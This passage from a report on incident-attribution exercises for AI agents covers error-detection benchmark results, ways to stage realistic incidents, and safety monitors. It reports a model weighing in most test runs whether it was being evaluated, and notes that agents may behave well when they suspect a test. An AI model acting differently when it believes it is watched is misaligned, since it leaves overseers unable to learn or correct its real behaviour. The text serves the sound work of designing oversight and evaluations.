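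On another benchmark, AFTraj, a similar classifier found 65.7% of injected errors but only 20.0% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%. Some of the gap between injected and natural errors may come from the tasks, because all the coding failures were injected. Zhu and Pu's best models found the origin in 97.2% of staged faults, but no model found the decisive step in more than 24.3% of failures from the collection by Chen and colleagues. Those failures came from other systems and had human labels, so the difference isn't due only to staging.

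Organisers can check whether the exercise is too easy by showing a colleague one log entry at a time. It is too easy if the colleague can pick out the staged error without seeing the other entries. Organisers can also reuse old incidents whose causes the company has firmly established, though these will mostly be the easier ones to solve.

Live agents may behave differently in an exercise if they suspect a test. In a pre-release test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. If an agent behaves well because it suspects a test, investigators have nothing to find. Organisers can avoid this by using recordings of past incidents, but an agent could still suspect a test when investigators run their own replays.

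No realistic number of exercises can show that the error rate is close to zero. Monitors that stop harmful actions before they take effect leave investigators with fewer incidents to attribute. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes such monitors as a core approach.

A team that expects an exercise about misaligned agents will suspect the agent much sooner than it would during normal work. The organisers can avoid this by adding staged incidents to the usual ticket queue without warning the team, provided that one manager knows which ones they are and can step in before the team suspends an innocent employee.
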